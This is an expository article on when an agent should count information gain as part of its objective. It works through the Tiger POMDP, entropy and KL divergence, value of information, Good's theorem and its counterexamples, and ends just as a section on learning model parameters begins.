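# Epistemic and extrinsic value in action selection: when an agent should count information gain as part of its goal

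## Acting on beliefs and improving them

Extrinsic value and epistemic value are two measures of how good an action looks before an agent (a person, animal, robot or program) takes it. An action's extrinsic value is how well its expected outcomes meet the agent's preferences. Its epistemic value is how much the agent expects to learn from it, provided that learning counts in the agent's objective. The two often favour different actions. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts with the example of a robot in a large office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner, but does not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh. It can set off for its destination as if it were on the likelier floor, or it can spend time looking for a sign on the wall.

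Researchers call this choice the trade-off between exploitation (acting on present knowledge) and exploration (acquiring more). They agree that a sensible robot sometimes reads the sign, but they disagree about why it should, and therefore about what its objective should include.

One answer is that information is valuable only as a means to reward. The robot reads the sign when knowing its floor will gain it more reward than it loses by taking the detour. A planner that maximises reward and looks far enough ahead will work this out without a separate term for information. Kaelbling and colleagues take this view, and they don't distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that drives forward and crashes has learned that it is in a dead end.

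The other answer is that an agent should count information gain as a goal in itself, alongside reward. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) attributes this position to active inference, a theory of perception and action developed in neuroscience. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, has a looser version of the same idea. It uses exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for novelty, surprise or information.

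In many problems, an agent that values information only as a means and one that values it as an end will choose the same action. But only the second will give up reward for information that could never change what it does. The two can also differ in how much reward they will give up for useful information.

### The Tiger problem

A small puzzle from Kaelbling and colleagues makes these quantities easy to compute. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, the tiger stays where it is, and the agent hears it on the left or the right. What it hears is correct 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door,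 the tiger moves behind a door at random and the problem starts again, so anything the agent learned about the old position is no longer useful.

An agent that opens a door at once loses 45 on average, because it is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100. Listening first looks better, and its benefit can be measured in two ways. The decision value of listening is how much the agent's expected reward rises if it chooses a door after hearing the sound instead of before. The other measure is how much the agent learns about the tiger from the sound, whatever it then does with that knowledge.

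### Measuring what an observation teaches

The agent's beliefs before an observation form its *prior*, a probability for each thing that might be true. Its beliefs afterwards form its *posterior*. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. For an unknown s and an observation o,

p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o).

In the Tiger problem, the prior probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. The agent hears the tiger on the left with probability 0.85 if it is there and 0.15 if it is on the right. After the agent hears it on the left once, the posterior for "left" is (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

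*Entropy* measures how uncertain a set of beliefs is:

H(p) = −Σ p(s) ln p(s),

where the sum runs over everything that might be true. It is zero when one possibility has probability 1, and largest when all the possibilities are equally likely. The entropies of independent unknowns add up. These are among the properties that the lecture notes *Statistical Uncertainty and Information* require of any measure of uncertainty. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Before listening, the agent's entropy about the tiger is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. After one sound it is 0.423 nats.

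A companion quantity, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how far one set of beliefs q has moved from another set p:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s)].

It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

*Information gain* is the drop in entropy that the agent expects from an observation it has not yet made. It averages over the observations that might come, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it:

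information gain = H(prior) − Σ p(o) H(posterior after o) = Σ p(o) D(posterior after o ‖ prior).

Both expressions always equal the *mutual information* between the unknown and the observation. On the first listen, either sound leaves the agent 85% sure of one side, so entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.423 nats, a gain of about 0.27 nats (0.39 bits). Calculating the divergence gives the same figure: 0.85 ln(0.85/0.5) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.5) = 0.27.

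That calculation does not use the payoffs of 10, −100 and −1, so the first listen would still yield 0.27 nats if opening the wrong door carried no penalty. Lindley proposed the measure in *The Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1956, building on Shannon's theory of communication. He deliberately left out the stakes because he meant the measure for experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

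The agent learns less from later listens than from the first, though each still carries a penalty of 1. A report for one side cancels a report for the other, so the agent's beliefs depend only on the difference between the two counts.

| Reports for "left" minus reports for "right" | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Entropy (nats) | Information gain from the next listen (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
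| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.270 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.423 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0.035 |

A single observation can leave the agent more uncertain than before. If an agent has heard "left" once and then hears "right", it returns to even odds, and its entropy rises from 0.423 to 0.693 nats. Yet information gain, which is an average taken before the observation, is never negative, as its divergence form shows. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Since −D(q ‖ p) is the average of ln(p/q) under q, it is at most ln 1 = 0. Every divergence in the sum is therefore zero or more, and so is the sum. The second sound has a divergence of 0.337 nats even though it raised the entropy, because it changed the agent's beliefs a lot. The gain is exactly zero only when no observation the agent thinks possible would change its beliefs.

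The guarantee that entropy will fall holds only on average, under the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the tiger is on the right, but the first sound made the agent 85% confident that it is on the left. The second listen will contradict the first with probability 0.85, and the agent's entropy will rise, on average across the two possible sounds, from 0.423 to about 0.61 nats. The agent could not have known this beforehand, and losing mistaken confidence is not a bad outcome. But a drop in entropy doesn't always mean that the agent's beliefs have moved closer to the truth.

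### Three kinds of uncertainty

If the agent doesn't know where the tiger is now, it is uncertain about the *present state*, which it cannot see directly. Information about that state is state information gain. The agent may also be unsure of the rules by which the situation produces what it observes, such as how reliable its own hearing is. These fixed quantities are the *parameters* of its model of the world, and information about them is parameter information gain. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a cup of tea, where whether it contains milk is a hidden state and what milky tea tastes like is a parameter.

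The same formula measures information about the hidden state and about the model's parameters, but an action can be informative about one and useless for the other. In the original Tiger problem, the agent knows that its hearing is right 85% of the time. Suppose instead that it thinks 85% and 50% are equally likely, where 50% would make the sounds uninformative. It then learns nothing about its hearing from the first sound, because "left" and "right" are equally likely under both hypotheses. The second sound provides about 0.03 nats of information about its hearing, because two sounds agree 74.5% of the time if its hearing is 85% accurate, but only half the time if it is 50% accurate.

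*Irreducible noise* is the uncertainty that remains once the agent knows both the state and the parameters. An agent that knew where the tiger was and how good its own hearing was still could not be certain which sound would come next. Before the agent first listens, "left" and "right" are equally likely, so the entropy of the sound is 0.693 nats. If the agent knew the tiger's position, the entropy would be 0.423 nats, which is the noise. The difference, 0.270 nats, is the information gain computed above, this time calculated from the entropy of the sound. In *Scaling active inference*, Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues (2019) also write state information gain as the entropy of the observation minus the entropy it would still have if the agent knew the state.

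An observation can be unpredictable without being informative. Suppose an agent knows that one slot machine pays out half the time in the long run, but considers every long-run rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for a second machine. The agent then gives each machine a probability of one half of paying out on the next pull, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.693 nats for both. Pulling the first machine gives the agent no information about its long-run rate, while pulling the second gives about 0.19 nats. Economists call the known odds *risk* and the unknown odds *ambiguity*, and Schwartenbeck and colleagues point out that the agent has to resolve the ambiguity before it can assess the risk.

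*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a purer example of noise, a machine whose display lights up at random in one of two colours at each step, with equal probability. The agent knows this rule from the start, so each colour carries one bit of surprise but no information gain, however long the agent watches.

### Belief states and POMDPs

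An agent that listens several times before choosing a door can keep track of what it has heard with a *belief state*, its current probability distribution over what it does not know, instead of storing the whole sequence of sounds. In the Tiger problem, the belief state is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that if the belief state is computed correctly, further detail about past actions and observations would add no information about the present state of the world.

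The formal setting is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, and three rules. A transition rule T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. An observation rule O gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to. A reward rule gives the payoff of each action in each state. "Markov" means that the present state and action carry everything relevant to what comes next. After taking action a and observing o, the agent replaces its belief state b by a new one, b′:

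b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states s, and the symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The sum carries the old beliefs through whatever the action may have changed, and the factor O then applies Bayes' rule. When the agent listens, the tiger stays put, and only Bayes' rule has work to do.

A policy for a POMDP assigns an action to every belief state. The reward for an action in a belief state is its average reward over the states the agent considers possible. Because the agent's beliefs follow from its observations and a correct model, this average is the true expected reward. The agent therefore cannot gain reward through wishful thinking, though Kaelbling and colleagues concede that it seems to be rewarded merely for believing it is in a good state. The reward includes no term for certainty itself.

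### The origin of the terms

The pairing of "extrinsic" with "epistemic" value comes from active inference. In *Active inference and epistemic value*, Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015) proposed that agents choose policies by minimising expected free energy, and showed that its negative splits into extrinsic and epistemic value. Extrinsic value is expected utility, with the agent's goals written as prior preferences over outcomes. Epistemic value, which they also called intrinsic value, is information gain. "Intrinsic" has a wider use in reinforcement learning, where Viteri and colleagues also apply it to rewards for prediction error and learning progress, so "epistemic" is the safer term for information gain alone.

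Later work divided epistemic value by what the information is about. Schwartenbeck and colleagues use *salience* for information about hidden states and *novelty* for information about parameters. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) still uses these terms, listing the three parts of the objective as extrinsic value, salience and novelty.

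In a commentary in the same journal volume, *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, Ortega and Braun (2015) allowed that such terms act as exploration bonuses under certain conditions, but offered another interpretation in which they represent the cost of processing information. Friston and colleagues held that their scheme resolves the exploration-exploitation dilemma because the agent pursues epistemic value until there is no more information to gain, then turns to exploitation. In the Tiger problem, however, an agent that waited for that point would never open a door. With hearing that is right 85% of the time, the gain from one more listen shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. The agent instead opens a door when the remaining gain is small enough relative to the reward at stake, and that comparison requires an exchange rate between nats and reward. Kandemir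 and Çelikok (2026) observe in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that the core theory does not specify one.

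## What information is worth to a decision-maker

Decision theory measures an observation by its decision value, the expected reward gained by choosing after it instead of before, so it doesn't need a rate for converting nats of information into reward. An observation that could never change the agent's choice therefore has no decision value, however much the agent would learn from it. The economist Hirshleifer (1967), in *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information*, wrote that "information is of value only if it can affect action".

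### The value of perfect and imperfect information

In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal the true state before the decision-maker chose. The value of perfect information is the most that a decision-maker should pay the clairvoyant. Write b(s) for the agent's belief that the state is s, and R(s, a) for the reward of action a in that state. Then

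value of choosing now = maxₐ Σ b(s) R(s, a),

value of choosing with perfect information = Σ b(s) maxₐ R(s, a),

where both sums run over the states. An agent that chooses now has to pick one action for all the states together. An agent that consults the clairvoyant can pick the best action for each state separately. The value of perfect information is the difference between the two.

Most observations reveal less than a clairvoyant would. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had already dealt with imperfect information in a 1961 book on statistical decisions, and Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, sets their formula beside Howard's. After an observation o, the agent picks the action that is best under its posterior, so

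value of choosing after the observation = Σ p(o) maxₐ Σ p(s | o) R(s, a).

The decision value of an observation is the expected value of choosing after observing, minus the value of choosing now. This doesn't account for what the agent gives up to observe, so an observation is worth making if its decision value is greater than the value of what the agent gives up.

In the Tiger problem, suppose the agent must open a door as soon as it stops listening, and the problem then ends. Opening a door at once is worth −45. After one sound, the agent opens the door on the quieter side and is right 85% of the time, so opening is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The first sound therefore has a decision value of 38.5. Listening carries a penalty of 1, so listening once and then opening is worth −7.5.

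| Plan | Expected reward from the door | After the penalty for listening | Information gain from the last listen (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at once | −45 | −45 | none |
| Listen once, then open | −6.5 | −7.5 | 0.270 |
| Listen twice, then open | −6.5 | −8.5 | 0.145 |

A second sound adds nothing to the expected reward from opening a door. Suppose the agent has heard the tiger on the left, so the right-hand door looks better. If it hears "left" again, it opens the right-hand door with more confidence. If it hears "right", the odds are even again and both doors are worth −45. The agent can open the right-hand door in either case, so it loses 1 unit of reward by listening to a sound that could not improve its choice. If it could listen a third time after conflicting sounds, the second listen would be worthwhile, because the agent would not have to choose at even odds.

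No fixed rate therefore converts information gain into decision value. The first listen is worth about 142 units of reward per nat, and the second is worth nothing. An agent that received a bonus of more than about 6.9 per nat would take the second listen anyway, because the bonus for its 0.145 nats would exceed the penalty of 1.

Decision value also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the agent can walk away for a reward of 0. One sound is then worthless, because opening a door at 85% confidence is worth −6.5 and the agent would still walk away. Two sounds together are worth about 5, because they agree 74.5% of the time, which makes the agent 97% sure and lets it expect 6.7 from opening a door. The information gains are still 0.270 and 0.145 nats, and they add up to the total gain from both sounds. Decision values don't add up this way, so an agent that valued each sound separately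 would never start listening.

The two quantities are still related. An observation with no information gain leaves every belief where it was, so it cannot improve a choice. Wei proves a more general bound for sequences of decisions. For a single decision, it implies that the decision value is at most

Rmax √(2 × information gain),

where Rmax is the largest reward or penalty at stake. For the first listen the limit is about 74, compared with an actual value of 38.5. For the second it is about 54, compared with an actual value of zero. A small information gain therefore limits what an observation can be worth, but a large one does not guarantee that it is worth anything.

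Listening also can't be worth more than perfect information. An agent that knew where the tiger was would always collect 10, so perfect information is worth 55 in the original problem. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* uses the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what a planner should spend on surveys or other investigations.

### Good's theorem

None of these decision values is negative, and this is true in general. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it chooses. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and in the Tiger problem it is the reward.

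The proof rests on the order in which the agent sums and maximises. For each action a and observation o, define

g(o, a) = Σ p(o | s) p(s) R(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states. This is the part of the action's expected reward that comes from the cases in which the agent would observe o. Adding up g(o, a) over all the observations gives the action's whole expected reward. So an agent that chooses now gets maxₐ Σ g(o, a), and an agent that observes first gets Σ maxₐ g(o, a), where the sums now run over the observations.

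Let a* be the best action to take now. After any observation o, the agent can still take a*, so maxₐ g(o, a) is at least g(o, a*). Summing over the observations gives

Σ maxₐ g(o, a) ≥ Σ g(o, a*) = maxₐ Σ g(o, a),

which is the theorem. The two sides are equal exactly when one action is best, or ties for best, after every observation that might come. The second listen in the Tiger problem is such a case.

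In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that wants to maximise total income. It can impose one tax regime on the whole country or give each state the regime that suits it best. The second policy cannot do worse, because the government could always give every state the same regime.

The theorem holds only in expectation, so a particular observation can still mislead the agent. An agent that acts on the first sound opens the tiger's door 15% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that doesn't listen.

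Good did not present the idea as new. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, traces it through Raiffa and Schlaifer to Leonard Savage, who proved a version in 1954, and then to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Ramsey plotted the expected utility of the best action against the agent's probability that some claim is true, and argued that the curve must bend upwards. An observation may raise or lower that probability, but the average of its possible new values equals its current value. Because the curve bends upwards, the average expected utility at the new values is greater than the expected utility at the current one.

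The same picture explains the Tiger results. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100 and opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110p. The value of the better option forms a V, with its lowest point of −45 at even odds. The first sound moves the agent from the bottom of the V to partway up one arm, so its expected reward rises. The second sound moves p from 0.85 to either 0.5 or 0.97. All three points lie on the same straight arm, so the expected reward does not change on average. Ramsey assumed that the agent could vary its action continuously, as a farmer can vary how much to plant. This gives a curve with no straight stretches, so every relevant observation has some value. Entropy is also curved everywhere, which is why the second sound has a positive information gain even though it has no decision value.

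Good assumed that the agent learns some fact for certain. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of cloth in poor light that makes "it is green" more likely but not certain. Skyrms weakened the assumption further, requiring only that the agent trust its future beliefs. Given that it will later assign some claim a probability of x, it must now assign that claim a probability of x.

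### Blackwell's ordering of experiments

An observation's value to a decision-maker depends on the decision, but some observations are better than others for everyone. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell defined one experiment as more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever their prior and payoffs, can expect to do at least as well with it. He proved that this is true exactly when someone with the result of the more informative experiment could simulate the other by adding randomness, without knowing anything else about the state.

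In the Tiger problem, for example, hearing that is 85% accurate is more informative in this sense than hearing that is 70% accurate, because an agent with the better hearing could imitate the worse by reversing about 21% of what it hears at random. Good's theorem is the special case in which the worse experiment is no experiment, which an agent can imitate by ignoring the result it has.

If one experiment is a noisy copy of another, it can't have a higher information gain than the original. So when Blackwell's ordering ranks two experiments, an information bonus is never larger for the worse one. But the ordering leaves many pairs unranked, while information gain assigns a number to every experiment.

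Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. One observation tells the agent whether the prize is in the first two boxes or the last two. Another tells it only whether the prize is in the first box. The agent has to answer a yes-or-no question and earns 1 for a correct answer.

| Observation | Information gain (nats) | Decision value if the question is "Is it in box 1?" | Decision value if the question is "Is it in box 1 or 2?" |
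|---|---|---|---|
| Which pair holds the prize | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Whether box 1 holds the prize | 0.562 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the question is whether the prize is in box 1, an agent without further information answers "no" and is right three times in four. Learning which pair of boxes holds the prize doesn't improve its accuracy. If the prize is in the first pair, boxes 1 and 2 are equally likely, so "yes" is no better than "no". If it is in the other pair, "no" was already right. An agent that chose the observation with the greater information gain would therefore choose the useless one. In some problems the payoffs make decision value equal to information gain, but in most the agent has to know what it will use an observation for in order to value it.

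### What counts as free

Good's theorem depends on several assumptions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and then examines what the proof presupposes. The simplest counterexamples are observations that cost no money but aren't free in Good's sense. Skyrms takes one from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs the match, he says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. He got the information he wanted, but used up the match to get it.

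Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of a reader who learns who the murderer is before starting *Murder on the Orient Express*. Knowing this makes the book less enjoyable, so the reader no longer has the same options as before. Neither example refutes the theorem, because in both the observation changes the outcomes, and a careful decision-maker would count that against observing. An information bonus ignores such losses. If the match were as likely to be wet as dry, striking it would earn the full 0.693 nats, so the agent's reward would have to include the loss of the match.

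Delay can also leave an agent worse off. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and can put off its decision for any finite time. If it always accepts free information, it never acts. Good's proof compares choosing now with choosing after one observation, so it does not justify observing forever.

### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

Many people have preferences that no expected-utility maximiser could have. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In Ahmed and Salow's version, a fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and four gambles pay the following amounts in millions of dollars.

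| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most people prefer A to B, but prefer D, a sure million, to C. These preferences violate the independence axiom, under which a preference between two gambles must not depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. A and B differ only if the number is 11 or less, and C and D differ in exactly the same way.

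Suppose someone with these preferences has to choose between C and D, and can first find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, both gambles pay a million. If it isn't, C offers ten chances in eleven of winning five million, and D offers a sure million. A person who would then take C knows that finding out will lead them to C whenever the choice matters. Because they prefer D now, they would pay a little to avoid finding out. A person who would instead take the sure million has the same reason to avoid the information when choosing between A and B.

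This also happens outside the Allais gambles. Bradley and Steele cite work going back to 1988, including a paper by the economist Peter Wakker, which shows that agents who violate independence will in some situations pay to avoid free evidence.

Some decision theorists take this as proof that such preferences are irrational, since a bookmaker who knew them could charge for withholding information. Ahmed and Salow collect several replies without endorsing them. One is that nobody meets bookmakers of this kind. Another is that the person could never have had D for free, because they knew they would switch to C after finding out. The philosopher Lara Buchak points out that evidence can mislead. An agent that dislikes risk more than expected utility theory allows may reasonably decide that the chance of being misled outweighs the benefit. An agent that could settle on D beforehand and keep to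 that plan would avoid the problem, since it would have no reason to avoid finding out.

The report on the lottery number provides about 0.35 nats of information. A bonus for information gain would therefore reward an agent with Allais preferences for getting the report, even though this makes the agent worse off by its own ranking. If a designer wants an agent to be cautious in this way, the bonus works against that caution. An agent that maximises expected reward has no such conflict, because the report can at worst be useless to it.

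### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Good also assumed that the agent has one exact probability for everything. Some philosophers and statisticians think limited evidence justifies only a range of probabilities, which they represent by a set of probability distributions. Bradley and Steele compare the set to a committee whose members each have exact beliefs.

In their example, urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin picks an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the agent learns which urn the coin picked, every member of the committee gives black a probability of one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once the agent learns that the urn is X, one member thinks it holds only black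 marbles and another thinks it holds only white ones, so the committee's probabilities for black now range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this effect *dilation*.

The agent's choice now depends on its rule for deciding with a range of probabilities. Under the gamma-maximin rule, it picks the action whose worst expected utility is highest. Once it learns which urn the coin picked, the bet's worst expected utility is −1, so it declines the bet and gets 0. It can foresee this, so it would give up anything up to 1 to avoid learning the urn. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld discussed similar cases in 2008. Grünwald and Halpern had already argued in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004) that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring relevant information.

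Bradley and Steele defend a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every member of the committee rates some other option above it. They prove that this rule always permits the agent to accept free evidence. It may also permit paying to avoid the evidence, but it never requires this. They argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can do better. When the rule permits both choices, it gives the agent no guidance on whether to look at the evidence.

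A follower of Good could reply that an agent with a single probability doesn't have this problem. If it considers every division of the marbles equally likely, learning which urn it is leaves the probability of black at one half, and the agent still takes the bet.

When an agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions, its information gain has no single value. For a committee member who thinks that all the black marbles are in X, learning which urn the marble came from reveals its colour, a gain of 0.693 nats. For a member who thinks that each urn holds five marbles of each colour, the gain is zero. The designer must decide whether to use the lowest figure, the highest, or something in between before such an agent can compute an information bonus.

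### Doubts about updating

The agent in Good's proof is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the action that looks best. Skyrms describes a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner should refuse the experiment, even if it is free. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the point applies much more widely, because agents have good reasons to be unsure how they will update, and this uncertainty can rationally require them to refuse free and relevant information.

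Even a small doubt about whether it will use information correctly can give an agent reason to avoid it. Suppose that an agent in the Tiger problem has heard "left" once and can either open a door now or first listen once more without penalty. If it updates correctly, listening again doesn't raise its expected reward. But suppose that, if it hears "left" again, there is a 1% chance that it will get confused and open the left-hand door. Before the second sound, opening the left-hand door has an expected reward of −83.5, compared with −6.5 for the right-hand door, so the 1% chance lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.77. Since listening again brings no gain to offset this loss, the agent should open the right-hand door now.

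Ahmed and Salow give an example in which an agent follows the standard rule for updating its beliefs and still loses money. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and the agent can judge its position only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 52, the agent learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. The agent can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or for a similar bet on even. Before looking, it considers odd and even equally likely, so it buys neither. If it looks when the hand is at 52, two of the three remaining positions are odd, so it gives "odd" a probability of two thirds, buys that bet and loses 60 cents. It buys the wrong bet at every other position too, so it always loses 60 cents by looking.

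The example violates Skyrms's trust condition. Whenever the agent comes to assign "odd" a probability of two thirds, the true position is even. After looking, the agent expects to gain about 7 cents from the bet, even though it knew before looking that it would lose 60 cents.

One could object that the agent should work out the exact position, since only a hand at 52 leaves exactly 51, 52 and 53 open. Ahmed and Salow reply that one can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is, and that people looking at a real clock may be in that situation. They also concede that the result depends on how the agent spreads its belief. If it gave the middle position a probability of 80%, looking would be worthwhile. The counterexample works only if each neighbouring position gets more than 25%. An agent that can inspect its own sensor reading and knows how the sensor works could infer the hand's position,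 so the example is a problem only for agents with limited access to their own evidence.

Ahmed and Salow replace Good's theorem with a weaker principle, under which a rational agent makes its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. For example, an agent betting on a clock's reading could satisfy this principle by using a machine that reads the clock exactly and places the right bet, even if the agent never sees the reading. Looking at the clock is a good idea for the agent only when it also makes the bet depend on the true reading.

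Looking at the clock cuts the agent's entropy about the position from 4.09 to 1.10 nats. A bonus based on how far entropy falls would be large, even though the look is certain to lose the agent money. The prisoner with the worm would also earn a full bonus for becoming certain of a falsehood. An agent calculates such a bonus from its own beliefs, so the calculation can't show that its way of updating is unreliable.

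### When others react to what the agent knows

Good's proof also assumes that the state of the world is independent of the agent's decision to look. This can fail if someone has predicted what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look into the opaque box and assumes that the predictor is just as accurate for people who receive this offer.

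*Evidential decision theory* judges an action by what the agent would expect to happen given that it takes that action. An evidential agent that peeks will take both boxes whatever it sees, because it then knows the contents and taking both adds $1,000. Before peeking, it therefore regards peeking as a sign that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the agent expects $900,000 from taking only the opaque box without peeking and $101,000 from peeking, so it refuses to peek. *Causal decision theory* considers only what the action would cause, and Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for it. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not it peeks, so it has no reason to avoid peeking.

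In games, other players can respond to what the agent knows during the game. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* identifies this as one of the main differences from decisions without competitors, because experimenting may change how competitors behave, and the state of the world may then depend on the agent's actions.

Suppose a coin toss will give $100 to one of two people and nothing to the other. Each values an amount of money at its square root, so $100 is worth 10 and $50 is worth about 7.1. Before the toss they can agree to split the money, and both would prefer to, because a certain 7.1 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0. Now suppose one of them can find out how the coin will land before deciding whether to agree.

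| What the person knows | Their expected utility |
|---|---|
| Neither person knows the result | 7.1 |
| They know it, and the other person doesn't suspect | 8.5 |
| They know it, and the other person knows that they do | 5.0 |

If the informed person can look in secret, they sign only when they are going to lose, and so gain from looking. If the other person knows that they have looked, their willingness to sign reveals the result, so the other person refuses and there is no agreement. The informed person would have paid not to look, or at least to keep the other person from knowing. Good's theorem still holds, because looking has removed an agreement that was available before.

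The information gain is 0.693 nats whether or not the other person knows about it, so a bonus would encourage the agent to look in either case. A reputation for seeking information could itself harm the agent. If others know that an agent receives such a bonus, they will assume it has looked, and it would struggle to convince them otherwise.

Hirshleifer found a similar gap between the value of private and public information in markets. In his example, everyone has 100 units of corn today and will have either 200 or 80 next year, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. People can trade claims to next year's corn that pay out in only one of the two cases. Someone who secretly learns which case will occur can sell the claims that won't pay out at the going price and buy more of those that will, which raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it at the same time, the price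 of the worthless claims falls to zero before anyone can sell, so everyone keeps the corn they started with and expected utility stays at 9.54.

The community as a whole gains nothing from knowing in advance which of the two cases will happen, yet each person has a strong incentive to find out first, so people spend too many resources on it. The result changes if people can also use the information to produce more. Hirshleifer showed this by letting each person give up a unit of corn today to grow 2.5 units for one of the two cases. Public information then became useful, because everyone could invest for the case that was going to happen.

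Public information can also do harm. If an announcement revealed the coin toss to both people before they signed, the person due to win would refuse to share, and each person's expected utility would again fall from 7.1 to 5.0. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after his 1971 article.

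## How an ideal planner explores without a bonus

After one sound in the Tiger problem, a second sound has no decision value if the agent must then open a door. This changes if the agent can also listen a third time. Opening the quieter door after one sound is worth −6.5. If the agent listens again instead, the second sound agrees with the first with probability 0.745, which makes the agent 97% sure and the door worth 6.68. With probability 0.255 the sounds conflict and the odds return to even. The agent then doesn't have to choose at −45, because it can listen once more before opening a door, which is worth −7.5. A second listen followed by at most one more is therefore worth

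−1 + 0.745 × 6.68 + 0.255 × (−7.5) ≈ 2.06.

This is better than −6.5, so the agent listens. It explores because of the rewards of 10, −100 and −1 alone.

### The Bellman equation over belief states

The calculation starts from the last decision and works backwards. Richard Bellman turned this method into a general equation in the 1950s. For an agent that cannot see the true state, the equation applies to belief states:

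V(b) = maxₐ [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ p(o | b, a) V(b′) ].

V(b) is the most reward the agent can expect from belief state b onwards, and b′ is its belief state after action a and observation o. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1, but it is 1 in the Tiger calculations here. The recursion assumes that the belief state fully summarises the past. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, list this as one of three conditions that together produce such an equation.

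Applying the equation repeatedly gives the value of the Tiger problem for an agent that starts at even odds and can open only one door.

| Most listens allowed | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −45 |
| 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | −7.5 |
| 3 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 3.59 |
| No limit | 5.16 |

With no limit, the best policy is to listen until one side has three more reports than the other. This takes about 4.2 listens on average, and the agent then picks the safe door 99.5% of the time. Opening the door is then worth 9.40 on average. Certainty would raise this by only 0.60, which is less than the penalty for listening again, so the agent stops although it could still learn more.

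The equation also shows why information tends to help. A plan for what to do after every possible series of sounds has one expected reward if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. Its value is therefore a straight line when plotted against the probability of "left". V(b) is the height of the best line at each point. The highest of several straight lines can only bend upwards, so V is *convex*. Ramsey's argument then applies to V too, which extends Good's theorem to sequences of decisions.

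Listening once and then opening the quieter door is worth −7.5 on average wherever the tiger is, so its line is flat and cuts off the bottom of the V formed by the lines for opening each door. If a second sound returns the agent to even odds, the agent can now expect −7.5 instead of −45, which is why listening a second time has become worthwhile.

### Learning the rules as well as the state

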